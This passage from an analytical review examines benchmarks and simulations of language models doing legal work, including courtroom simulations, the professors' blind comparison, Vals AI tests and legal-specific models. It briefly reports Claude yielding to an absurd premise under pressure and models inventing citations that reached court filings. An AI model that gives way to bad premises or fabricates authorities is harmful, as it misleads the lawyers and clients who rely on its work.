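|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
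| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that no model was best at everything. GPT-5.2 was weak at filling in the parties' details but the best at using evidence in the first trial. An average over all the skills would hide this, and someone who wanted a model only for drafting might reasonably choose one other than GPT-5.2. The differences need some caution, though, because GPT-5.2 led Kimi-K2.5 by only 0.01 on legal reasoning, and on appeal Kimi-K2.5 used evidence better, scoring 0.59 to GPT-5.2's 0.55.

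To find out whether drafting affects the trial, the researchers replaced the lawyer's draft with a better or worse one and ran the next trial again. The better draft followed a reference answer. In the worse one, they deleted important parts or reversed their meaning. The trial scores, out of 100, changed as follows:

| Change to the draft | Trial | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | First | 54.70 | 62.73 |
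| Improved | Second | 56.83 | 66.83 |
| Damaged | First | 55.14 | 28.19 |
| Damaged | Second | 57.78 | 29.72 |

A bad draft cut the trial score roughly in half, an effect that separate tests of drafting and advocacy could not have shown. This is the most direct evidence for testing the stages of a case together.

Part of the fall, however, comes from the way the grader marks the trial. The score is the average of three marks, for consistency with the written pleading, use of facts and evidence, and legal reasoning. A lawyer who notices a mistake in the complaint and argues the correct position in court can lose marks for inconsistency. Qwen3.5-Plus, the default lawyer in LegalWorld, normally scores 0.62 for consistency in the first trial. If that fell to zero, the trial score would drop by

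62 ÷ 3 ≈ 21 points.

The actual drop was 27 points. If Qwen3.5-Plus was the lawyer here too, at least six of those points came from worse use of evidence or worse legal reasoning, though the marking scheme could account for most of the drop.

The changes were also more drastic than ordinary drafting mistakes. Few lawyers reverse their client's claims, and the improved drafts gave the evaluated model material from the reference answer to use in court. A more informative experiment would introduce typical errors one at a time, such as a wrong date or a missing penalty clause, and measure how often the lawyer recovers from each.

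The link between the first trial and the appeal is weaker than the link between drafting and trial, because in LegalWorld the real case determines who appeals, whatever happened in the simulation. If the real bakery lost and appealed, the simulated bakery will also appeal, even if its lawyer won the first trial.

Zuo and colleagues also tried a learning method similar to AgentCourt's. After a case, the lawyer wrote a short note of general advice for later disputes of the same type. Across three common types of dispute, the notes raised the average overall score from 61.56 to 65.29 out of 100. The gain was 4.20 points on the cases that had produced the notes but only 2.34 on new ones, so some of the advice probably did not apply beyond the original cases.

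### Models arguing with models

Critics can object that a high score in any of these simulations shows only that a model handles other models well. A simulated client may answer more clearly than a frightened tenant would, and a simulated opponent may miss a weakness that an experienced lawyer would exploit.

Research on customer service supports this concern. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models that imitated users. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that made the systems they tested look more successful than they were. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that a system's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also found that simulation overestimated performance on moderately difficult tasks but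 underestimated it on hard ones, so researchers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

LegalWorld's own checks suggest that legal simulations can also be too easy. The researchers gave some simulated clients poor legal knowledge, unstable emotions, a confused way of telling their story and a reluctance to disclose information. A model grader scored the clients' behaviour out of 10. Legal knowledge fell from 8.2 for the easiest clients to 4.9 for the most difficult, as intended, but willingness to disclose information fell only from 9.2 to 8.2. Clients instructed to hold back still told their lawyers a great deal, which makes interviewing them easier than it should be.

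Jia and colleagues ran their tests with GPT-4o as the environment model and then with Qwen3-32B. The scores changed, but the five models they compared ranked in the same order. If the second order were random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 120. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on the tendencies of one environment model, but it can't rule out the influence of tendencies that both share.

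Zhang, Shi and colleagues checked whether their simulated clients behaved as instructed. The clients could be cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial, and people who read extracts from the conversations identified the intended style 96.9 per cent of the time. This shows that the styles were distinct, but not that real withdrawn clients behave the same way. The researchers accept that real people may mix styles or change during a conversation.

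Zuo and colleagues recruited 217 people with legal training through Chinese universities to rate the simulated cases. The cases averaged 8.96 out of 10 for realistic procedure and 8.98 for staying in role. These ratings make it less likely that the simulated hearings were nonsense, but a hearing can follow correct procedure and still have a weak opponent.

The researchers also compared the simulated judgments with the real ones and reported an average match of 8.28 out of 10. Their formula takes the square root of partial matches, which raises the score. An element that matched by 49 per cent would score 7.

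The most persuasive reply is that simulations can expose a model's failures, even if they can't certify that it is fit to advise real people. Zhang, Shi and colleagues say this of their own test, and acknowledge that a system could learn to do well against their simulated clients without becoming a competent interviewer. On this view, even an easy simulation is useful, because a model that can't get the delivery note out of a talkative simulated client is unlikely to get it out of a reluctant real one.

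Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users bring out different failures from real ones. Some mistakes in a simulated hearing may therefore be reactions to another model's odd behaviour that would not happen with a human client or opponent. Researchers could estimate how many by having people play the client or opposing lawyer in a sample of the same cases and checking which failures remain.

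## The case for lawyers reviewing the work

An answer key or a rubric requires someone to decide in advance what good legal work looks like. Supporters of expert review would rather have lawyers judge the finished work. Two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions on a hard legal question and both do the job well, so there may be no single correct answer to put in a key. LegalBench left such questions out, although they are much of what clients pay for. A lawyer can still tell whether an answer deals with the difficult point, and can judge it more fairly without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

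### Sixteen contracts professors

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) ran a blind comparison with sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools, all of whom teach contract law from the same casebook. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty. Ten are about a particular case or statute, ten about legal doctrine, ten about invented facts and ten about policy. In one of the invented cases, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the promise by bullhorn halfway through the race. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

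Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers told them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. Two AI systems also answered the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no outside materials, while NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model, could consult the casebook. The researchers asked both systems for answers of about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers the professors had supplied with their questions.

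Finally, the professors compared the answers two at a time, without seeing who wrote them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie and never judged their own work. They made 2,918 comparisons in all, some of them between the two AI systems.

The AI systems won 75.33 per cent of their comparisons with professors. All sixteen reviewers preferred the AI systems overall, and the lowest rate for any reviewer was 56 per cent. Gemini's advantage wasn't limited to remembering the law, since it won 74.24 per cent of comparisons on invented cases, its lowest rate, and 77.17 per cent on questions about a case or statute, its highest.

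The professors themselves varied enormously. Their individual win rates against the AI systems ran from 2.96 to 51.15 per cent, so the best of them held their own. Because some pairs of authors met more often than others, Salinas and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each author a strength and predicts the result of any pairing:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

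Two sides of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 1.1 gives the stronger side a 75 per cent chance. On this scale Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, so access to the casebook evidently didn't help.

Reviewers could also flag any answer so poor that it would harm a student's learning. For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of its reviewers who flagged it, and averaged those shares. The average was 3.53 per cent for the AI systems and 12.06 per cent for the professors, whose individual rates ranged from 1.00 to 39.75 per cent. Because the flag covered both misstatements of the law and bad explanations of it, we can't tell from these rates how many answers had each problem.

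Reviewers may have favored answers for being longer. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance from 50% to about 65%. But the AI systems won more often than length and six other features of the writing predicted, so Salinas and colleagues reasonably conclude that content accounts for part of the preference.

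A bigger reservation is that the professors had only three minutes and no books. Their answers are a fair comparison for a chatbot that answers students' questions, but a poor guide to what a lawyer would produce for a client. The sixteen professors were also volunteers from a pool of 60, and those from the most prestigious schools were over-represented, which probably made the competition harder for the models, if anything.

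The two systems date from 2025, so the researchers used a model grader to cover newer ones. The grader ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the average professor.

A 90-word answer can explain whether a bakery may withhold payment for a defective oven, but it leaves little room to find out whether the bakery signed a delivery note, check which court decisions are still good law, or draft a complaint that holds up against the seller's reply. A student's question also already makes the legal issue clear. Only two of the 40 questions rested on a clear misunderstanding that the answer had to correct, which is too few to test for sycophancy. Salinas and colleagues accept that their results are not evidence about longer tutoring conversations or whether students learn more.

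### Replaying a Supreme Court argument

Oral argument is a much harder test of a lawyer's ability to respond. In October 2024 the lawyer Adam Unikowsky argued before the US Supreme Court in *Williams v. Reed*, a case about whether people can bring federal civil rights claims without first completing a state's administrative process. For *Automating oral argument*, he later gave Claude 4.0 Opus the written briefs and main precedents, added a few tips on advocacy, and asked it the questions the Justices had asked him. He also had a synthetic voice read the answers and spliced the audio into the Court's recording.

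He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. He found Claude's answers clear and responsive, and some used arguments he hadn't thought of. In a few places Claude didn't understand what a Justice was getting at, though he noted that this happens to human lawyers too.

An expert was judging work from his own practice and could compare it with his own performance, but the review wasn't blind. The same lawyer chose the case, prepared the model and judged the result, and comparing the model with himself could have made him too generous or too harsh. The real argument had been public for months before he ran the experiment, so the transcript may have been in Claude's training data.

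The replay is only partly interactive. Claude had to answer a series of difficult questions and keep its position consistent, which a single question doesn't require. But its answers could not change the later questions, because the Justices had asked their follow-ups in response to Unikowsky. Suppose Unikowsky had told a Justice that a state may never make claimants finish its own process first, and Claude had said that a state sometimes may. A real Justice would have asked Claude when. In the replay, the next question would still address Unikowsky's "never", and Claude would not have to defend its concession.

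Unikowsky tidied the transcript and left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers. At those points, Claude's argument had diverged from the original, so a live Justice could have pressed Claude on something new. Having another model play the Justices would restore the follow-up questions, but researchers would have to show that it asks what real Justices would ask.

Unikowsky also asked Claude a deliberately absurd question: to give three ways the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his clients. Claude was reluctant at first because the Amendment has nothing to do with the case, but gave three fluent reasons when he insisted. Unikowsky takes this as proof of quick thinking. He argues that a model so much better than people at hard questions should also be better at easier ones, just as a computer that can multiply 100-digit numbers can multiply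 two-digit ones.

The analogy is weak because questions that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for models, and vice versa. Claude produced three arguments from an irrelevant amendment, yet missed the point of some ordinary questions that a human advocate might have understood at once. Its change of mind is also a little worrying, because a good advocate should usually resist politely when a Justice presses a bad premise.

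His reply to the problem of invented cases is stronger. Lawyers at oral argument are supposed to rely on the briefs and the record, which the model is given, so it should be less likely to make anything up. That defence doesn't apply to legal research, where the model has to find the authorities itself.

### Research with a lawyers' baseline

Vals AI has tested AI tools on research and other legal work with help from law firms since its first study in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the legal services company Cognia supplied lawyers for comparison with the AI tools in that study, and that Vals AI's software marked the unsigned responses against reference answers. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the AI tools did better than the lawyers on easy cases and worse on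 complex ones.

The follow-up, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, came closer to full expert review. Firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions from everyday practice, with reference answers. Lawyers from an American firm answered the questions over two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the anonymised responses, giving 50 per cent of the weight to accuracy, 40 per cent to the sources cited and 10 per cent to whether the answer was ready to send to a colleague or client.

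The lawyers scored 69 per cent, while four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent. Three were legal products and the fourth was ChatGPT, a general-purpose one. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products, but they scored six points higher on sources. These lawyers had far more time than the contracts professors and could look things up, so their lower score is harder to attribute to rushed work.

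The marking may still have favoured the machines. The evaluators checked answers against lists of required points, and the lawyers' shorter answers could omit a listed point that a client didn't need. Vals AI acknowledges this. It also let companies withdraw their products before publication, which can hide poor results. It had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

Lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI credits them with an edge where the work called for context, judgment or the law of several jurisdictions. Its figures for the size of each side's advantage are puzzling, though. The AI products were ahead on 75 per cent of the questions, by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers' average margin was 9 points where they led. Taken together, those figures imply an overall lead of at least

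0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points,

yet the overall scores differ by only five to nine. At least one of the margins must rest on a different calculation, so the overall scores are the safer guide.

### Lawyers write the test, software marks it

Expert marking takes a lot of time. The professors' 2,918 comparisons would have taken about 36 hours at 45 seconds each. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* covers 91 models and 208 questions, or 18,928 answers, many of them far longer than 500 words. At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer would need more than 3,100 hours to read them all once. Practising lawyers therefore write and check the questions, reference answers and rubrics, and GPT 5.4, which was first checked against three human reviewers, marks the answers.

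Experts also wrote the questions for Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a joint project with the Talent Mobility Fund. A third test, on civil legal help, appeared in November 2026. The best results are not directly comparable because the tests count different things.

| Test | Tasks | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 208 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% of answers met the whole rubric |
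| Immigration | 262 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.44% of rubric items met on average; 26.3% of answers met the whole rubric |
| Civil legal help | 252 simulated conversations | Qwen 3.8 Max | 76.37% of the rubric score |

In the research test, an answer that misses one required point scores zero. Vals AI defends this rule on the ground that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it may read well while omitting something critical. The rule also makes scores fall quickly as rubrics get longer. A model that meets each item 90 per cent of the time, independently, would fully satisfy a ten-item rubric only

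0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent of the time.

This is one reason why 55.77 per cent looks so low next to the leading model's 88.56 per cent on the short tasks Guha and colleagues collected in LegalBench. The leaderboard lists no lawyer's score, and a busy associate might also miss one item in ten, so the result doesn't show that models are worse than lawyers at this work. It also doesn't show which model is best, because Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next three models by a single question.

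The pattern of failures is more useful. Across all the models, 28.4 per cent of answers were fully correct, but only 20.7 per cent were on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Every model did worse on those questions than on the rest. Averages by area of law ranged from 48.8 per cent in health law to 15.9 per cent in family law, though only 22 questions covered family law.

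One of the public sample questions shows how much a lawyer's wording can help a model. A Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers no longer hold their temperature, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The question is whether the haulage company can stop paying. One model's answer is no, because this is a "finance lease", under which the company must keep paying once it has accepted the goods. That classification relies on the question's statement that the finance company handed over a copy of its purchase contract before the lease was signed. A real client might never mention that. Lou and Shin would call the resulting score an upper bound on how well the model does for someone without a lawyer.

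In the immigration test, models were consistently better at explaining the general rules than at applying them to the person asking. They also did worse on new law. Without web search, they met 64.0 per cent of rubric items on established law but 7.3 per cent of items on policies from 2025 and 2026. Even the best model with web search met only 43.1 per cent of the recent items. A static benchmark from 2023 could not have revealed this gap, but a rubric written by experts in 2026 will also go out of date unless they keep revising it.

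The civil legal help test was fully interactive because it used simulated conversations. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* describes how 23 models handled scenarios developed with legal-aid experts and set in six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, the evaluated model could search the web and ask questions, and an automated grader applied the experts' rubrics. Models met 78 to 87 per cent of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30 to 50 per cent of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group. They often suggested a national directory instead, leaving the user to work out which office covers their area.

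No model met 80 per cent of the criteria, the threshold Vals AI set for a dependable first contact. The top three were within the margin of error of one another. Useful comparisons would be how many legal-aid workers would reach 80 per cent under the same conditions, and how people fare with no help. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. A model that misses the threshold could still be better than what many of them have now.

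Vals AI ran this test with NextLadder Ventures, which had joined a $40 million investment in Vals AI three months earlier, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal. NextLadder therefore has a reason to want Vals AI's tests to succeed, but no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

### Fabricated citations in court

Real courts have reviewed a good deal of AI-assisted work, mostly when something went wrong. According to Vals AI's October 2025 report, there had been more than 370 reported instances worldwide of practitioners using AI to prepare court submissions that contained invented citations, incorrect legal analysis or both.

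These cases prove that the problem is real and that lawyers sometimes file a model's work without checking it. They don't provide an error rate, because the count depends on three quantities that nobody has measured together:

reported cases = submissions prepared with AI × share containing such an error × share of those that someone detects and reports

If lawyers had used AI for 1,000,000 submissions, with errors in 0.1 per cent of them and a 37 per cent chance of detection, there would be 370 reported cases. There would be just as many from 100,000 submissions with errors in 1 per cent, so the same count is compatible with error rates that differ by a factor of ten. The count can also rise while models improve. If lawyers used AI five times as often and the error rate halved, the number of cases would more than double.

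The count is probably also a poor guide to the kinds of error models make. An invented case is easy to expose because the opposing lawyer can look it up and find nothing. An argument the model overlooked gives the lawyer nothing to look up, yet missing elements are what lower scores on Vals AI's research test. Careful lawyers also remove some invented citations before a judge sees them, so the court record reflects lawyers' checking as well as models' reliability.

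There is even less evidence from hearings. Unikowsky describes a man without a lawyer who tried to present his case to a New York appeal court through an AI avatar in March 2025, without asking permission. The judges were displeased, but their reaction is little evidence of how well a model would have answered their questions. Unikowsky suggests an experiment in which a court would let people without lawyers use AI at oral argument if they told it to cite only cases in the briefs. This would produce real exchanges for lawyers to review, including the follow-up questions missing from his replay.

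Guha, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *There is no free benchmark* (2025) that little information existed on the performance and risks of widely marketed legal AI tools. None of the evaluations here follows a model's work into a real case, so they don't show whether a higher benchmark score means fewer errors in practice. A law firm could start to find out by having its lawyers record every correction they make to drafts from several models, without knowing which model wrote which draft. If drafts from the models with the best scores on Legal Research Bench also needed the fewest serious corrections, the firm would have a reason to trust the benchmark when choosing its next model.

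## Did legal training make specialised models fail in dialogue?

Legal-specific models have scored at or near the bottom in several tests built around hearings or client interviews. *AgentCourt* attributes this to their training, reporting that models such as ChatLaw-33B show "severe overfitting to standardized legal tasks" and sometimes cannot produce a coherent reply in a courtroom scene. If that is correct, more legal training of the usual kind could make a model worse at conducting a case. But the models may simply be weak or old, in which case developers could keep the legal training and start from a better model.

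### Scores on CourtBench

The main evidence for the overfitting claim is CourtBench, a collection of 124 four-option questions, each set partway through a hearing. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, wrote the questions from real case backgrounds, and senior lawyers checked and revised them. Each question gives the case background, what the judge and lawyers have said so far and the current point at issue. The model being tested must choose the most appropriate response and answer with a single letter.

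In the bakery's case, a question might stop just after the seller's lawyer produces the signed delivery note. The options for the bakery's lawyer might be to deny the signature, argue that accepting delivery did not mean accepting a faulty oven, change the subject to the late delivery, or ask for an adjournment.

CourtBench is about dialogue, but it is a static test because nobody responds to the model's choice. A model that can't recognise a sensible reply among four probably can't write one either, but CourtBench doesn't test this directly.

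| Model | Correct out of 124 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 66.13% |
| GPT-4o-mini with notes from 1,000 simulated cases | 80 | 64.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search over the case database | 72 | 58.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 52.42% |
| Lawyer-LLaMA-13B | 42 | 33.87% |
| HanFei-7B | 33 | 26.61% |
| ChatLaw-33B | 1 | 0.81% |

The two versions of GPT-4o-mini with notes or search received reference material with each question. The legal-specific models (the bottom three) did not, so the fairest comparison for them is with plain GPT-4o-mini.

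Blind guessing would produce an average of

124 × 0.25 = 31 correct answers,

with a standard deviation of √(124 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.8. HanFei's 33 is well within that range, and a guesser would do at least as well more than a third of the time. Lawyer-LLaMA's 42 is harder to put down to luck, since a guesser would reach it only about 2 per cent of the time.

ChatLaw's score is far too low to be explained by poor legal judgment. A model that knew no law would still guess the right letter about a quarter of the time, and its chance of getting one or none right would be about 1 in 70 trillion. Choosing the same letter every time would also produce about 31 correct answers, unless the answer key almost never used that letter. Most likely, nearly all of ChatLaw's replies were unusable, and AgentCourt reports that the model often failed to generate valid responses. If ChatLaw was guessing whenever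 it gave a letter, one correct answer suggests about four usable replies. The score is therefore almost no evidence of which courtroom strategies ChatLaw would prefer.

This kind of failure also occurs outside courtroom dialogue. Fuzi-Mingcha scored 7.8 per cent on LawBench's four-option knowledge questions, far below the score expected from guessing.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and is also the model inside AgentCourt's trained lawyer, so the options and answer key may favour the kind of reply it produces. The advantage can't have been overwhelming, because plain GPT-4o-mini got only 65 of its own questions right, perhaps because the lawyers had changed many of them. Still, three of the top four entries run on GPT-4o-mini and the fourth also comes from OpenAI, so the gap between them and the legal-specific models may be somewhat exaggerated.

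Debates are closer to real dialogue. In AgentCourt, lawyers compared debates over 40 cases and preferred the trained lawyer agent to all three legal-specific models. But only the agent had notes, so the debates can't isolate the effect of legal training either.

### Were the models good at static tasks?

A model that has overfitted to static legal tasks should at least perform well on them. AgentCourt describes the legal-specific models' performance as decent on LawBench and declining on CourtBench, but the LawBench scores in its appendix don't fit that description very well.

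| LawBench task | GPT-4o-mini | HanFei-7B | Lawyer-LLaMA-13B | ChatLaw-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting articles | 16.84 | 17.03 | 12.33 | 11.74 |
| Identifying the dispute | 18.40 | 6.39 | 8.25 | 8.04 |
| Identifying the topic | 31.20 | 30.20 | 4.40 | 19.80 |
| Consultation | 16.74 | 16.06 | 16.94 | 16.55 |

Legal-specific models lead GPT-4o-mini in two of the table's twelve comparisons, by about 0.2 points each time. Both leads are on tasks scored by automatic word matching, which is a poor measure of legal quality. Lawyer-LLaMA scored 4.4 per cent at identifying which of 20 equally common topics a question was about, where guessing would score 5 per cent.

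The specialised models did poorly on both static tasks and CourtBench, so their weakness in dialogue was not caused by too much training for static tasks. It is uncertain whether GPT-4o-mini produced the figures under its name, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because the alternative is also a general model.

The wider LawBench results are similar. In 2023, Fei and colleagues tested nine legal-specific models alongside general models on all 20 tasks. General models took the top six places, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT clearly ahead. These results don't support Jia and colleagues' general claim that legal-specific models match the GPT series on static tests, although the nine models did not include the two that Jia and colleagues tested.

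### The comparison that would show overfitting

To find out whether legal training did harm, researchers need scores for the same model before and after the training:

static change = static score after legal training − static score before

dialogue change = dialogue score after legal training − dialogue score before

If legal training overfits a model to static tasks, its static score should rise and its dialogue score should fall relative to its base model. A comparison with an unrelated model can't show either change. Suppose a weak base model scores 20 on static questions and 15 in dialogue, and legal training raises those scores to 30 and 18. A strong general model scores 35 and 60. The legal model is close to the strong model on static questions and far behind it in dialogue, which is easy to mistake for overfitting even though legal training improved both scores.

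AgentCourt compares its three legal-specific models only with unrelated ones. According to Fei and colleagues, ChatLaw-33B was built from the general model Anima-33B, and Lawyer-LLaMA from Chinese-LLaMA-13B. HanFei's developers trained it as a legal model from the start, so the right comparison would be with a copy saved before its final legal tuning. There is also some doubt about which ChatLaw the researchers used, because AgentCourt describes ChatLaw-33B as a mixture of experts, a design with several specialised sub-networks, rather than as a version of Anima.

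In LawBench, Fei and colleagues found that legal fine-tuning usually improved a model's static score over that of its base model. They attributed the disappointing results of legal-specific models largely to weak base models and suggested fine-tuning stronger ones. The overfitting argument requires an improvement in static scores, but successful training would also produce one. Testing the argument therefore also requires the change in dialogue performance, which LawBench doesn't measure.

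### Failures in interviews and hearings

Jia and colleagues tested two legal-specific models in conversation, so their results are more relevant here than CourtBench's. The table compares these models with two small general models from Alibaba's Qwen series. "None" means the model never completed the task.

| Score out of 100 | LawLLM-13B | Chatlaw2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
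| Yes-or-no legal questions | 56.3 | 60.6 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| Open-ended legal questions | 47.3 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| Open-ended questions in a consultation | 20.8 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| Content of a complaint | 2.9 | 17.0 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| Content of a defence | None | 0.9 | 59.7 | 51.5 |
| Judgment in a civil hearing | None | None | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Correct charge in a criminal hearing | 17.4 | None | 49.3 | 44.9 |

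The two legal-specific models, LawLLM and Chatlaw2, answered legal questions moderately well, though guessing would earn roughly half the marks on the yes-or-no questions. They almost never finished a case when acting as judges. Neither produced a judgment in any of the 93 civil cases. LawLLM identified the right charge in 12 of the 69 criminal cases, and Chatlaw2 in none.

Drafting a complaint is the most telling task, because the small general models also did badly in civil hearings. Chatlaw2 was only three points behind Qwen3-4B on open-ended legal questions, but 67 points behind when it had to interview a client and write a complaint. A general lack of legal knowledge can't easily explain this difference, so Jia and colleagues have good reason to suspect a problem with interaction. But they didn't compare either legal-specific model with its own base model, so their results can't show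 whether legal training caused the problem.

Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction*, found a similar weakness with a test called MILE. In each of 693 scenarios taken from Chinese judgments of 2024, the evaluated model interviews a client played by GPT-4o and then drafts a complaint. GPT-4o also grades the interview, two turns at a time, for how actively the model asks and answers questions, how professional it is and how logically it proceeds.

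LawLLM averaged 55.6 out of 100 for its interviews, Wisdom-Interrogatory 51.8 and Fuzi-Mingcha 49.5. A general model, Baichuan2-Chat-7B, scored 68.4. Wisdom-Interrogatory comes closest to the pattern that overfitting predicts. Its developers built it on Baichuan-7B, and it had the best score of all 51 models on LawBench's recitation task, yet it interviewed clients much less well than Baichuan2-Chat, the successor to its base model. But Baichuan2-Chat is newer and was trained for conversation, so its score does not show how well Baichuan-7B would have interviewed clients before the legal training.

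### LegalOne's last place

The most recent example is LegalOne-8B. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model averages 71.19 on the static benchmark LexEval, compared with 60.06 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. The older models had no such clear lead over comparable general models. Some of LegalOne's lead could come from leaked questions, because LexEval has been public since 2024.

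In *DLawBench*, where models interview simulated clients and write a memo, Zhang, Shi and colleagues ranked LegalOne-8B last of 26 models. It scored 0.076 out of 1 for legal reasoning, compared with 0.125 for the model just above it, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. LegalOne's memos covered only about a fifth of the relevant facts. It scored 0.268 for basing claims on what the client had said, while every other model scored above 0.6.

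The test was hard on LegalOne in one respect. Half of each model's score comes from cases under American law, and all of LegalOne's legal training documents were Chinese. A simple calculation limits how much this can explain. If LegalOne had scored zero on every American case, its score for legal reasoning on the Chinese cases would be

2 × 0.076 = 0.152.

That is slightly above the overall scores of the two Olmo models, but well below the 0.264 of the model in 23rd place. By the same reasoning, LegalOne's score for supported claims on Chinese cases could be at most 0.536, which is still below every other model's overall score. Unfamiliar law may explain part of the failure, but LegalOne probably did poorly on Chinese cases too.

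Zhang, Shi and colleagues conclude that specialising in law does not by itself solve the problem of consultation. That conclusion is sound, but much weaker than the claim that specialising caused the problem. Qwen3-8B was not among the 26 models, and the only other models with a size in their name have 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Qwen3-8B might also have done badly, since it scored only 5.8 for its civil judgments when Jia and colleagues made it the judge.

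### Size, age and memory

Size does not explain the earlier failures well. ChatLaw-33B is the largest of AgentCourt's three legal-specific models and came last. Qwen3-4B is less than a third the size of LawLLM-13B and drafted far better complaints. Larger models did not always do better in static tests either. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compared nine models on three legal benchmarks, and a Qwen3 model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time beat conventional models with 7 or 8 billion. Nemotron-9B came last with 17.7 per cent. Size could still matter for LegalOne, whose known competitors are much larger.

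The models' age is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. AgentCourt's three legal-specific models were all available for LawBench in 2023, while GPT-4o-mini appeared in July 2024, after a year of rapid progress. But Baichuan2-Chat-7B also dates from 2023, and it scored 13 to 19 points higher than the legal-specific models in MILE. LegalOne dates from 2026, so age can't explain its results.

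Some models may have been unable to take in enough text. For LawBench, Fei and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens, cutting off the end of longer prompts, and left out tasks with very long documents, which most models of the time couldn't handle. In AgentCourt, each simulated lawyer generated about 3,361 tokens per round of debate. If the end of a CourtBench prompt were cut off, the model wouldn't receive the four options or the instruction to reply with one letter, and could hardly give a valid answer. This might have contributed to ChatLaw's score, but AgentCourt doesn't report how long the prompts were or how it handled any that exceeded a model's limit.

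A limit on text length explains the failures in the hearings less well. LawLLM's civil hearings averaged 2.5 turns out of a possible 50, so they broke down well before the conversation itself became long.

### Trouble following instructions

The most convincing immediate cause is that many of these models were bad at following instructions. In the drafting tasks set by Jia and colleagues, the model has to signal when it has finished asking questions. LawLLM averaged exactly 20 turns in the complaint interviews and 15 in the defence interviews, the maximum for each, so it never ended an interview itself. A model acting as judge has to state whom it is addressing, or the hearing can stall. A model could know a great deal of law and still fail to do either.

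Part of MILE's complaint score depends on whether the model has correctly entered the parties' details, such as their names, birth dates and addresses. The model only has to ask for these details and copy them, which needs no legal reasoning. Baichuan2-Chat-7B scored 79.4 for the client's details and 78.4 for the defendant's. LawLLM scored 49.9 and 38.5, Wisdom-Interrogatory 13.0 and 18.1, and Fuzi-Mingcha 53.3 and 5.9.

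Legal training might have damaged this ability. Training on new material can erode what a model could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on thousands of examples in which a legal question leads straight to an answer may become less likely to ask the client for a missing date. If so, the overfitting argument would be broadly correct, although the damaged skill would be following instructions rather than courtroom advocacy.

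Some models may have had little of this ability before their legal training. Lawyer-LLaMA descends from the original LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions. Its developers trained it on general and legal instructions together, so its failures could come from too little general training rather than too much legal training. General models also fail in the same ways. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters and no legal specialisation, averaged 1.2 turns in civil hearings and scored 0.8 for its judgments. In MILE, the general model Mistral-7B scored 23.4 for its interviews, less than half the score of the weakest legal-specific model.

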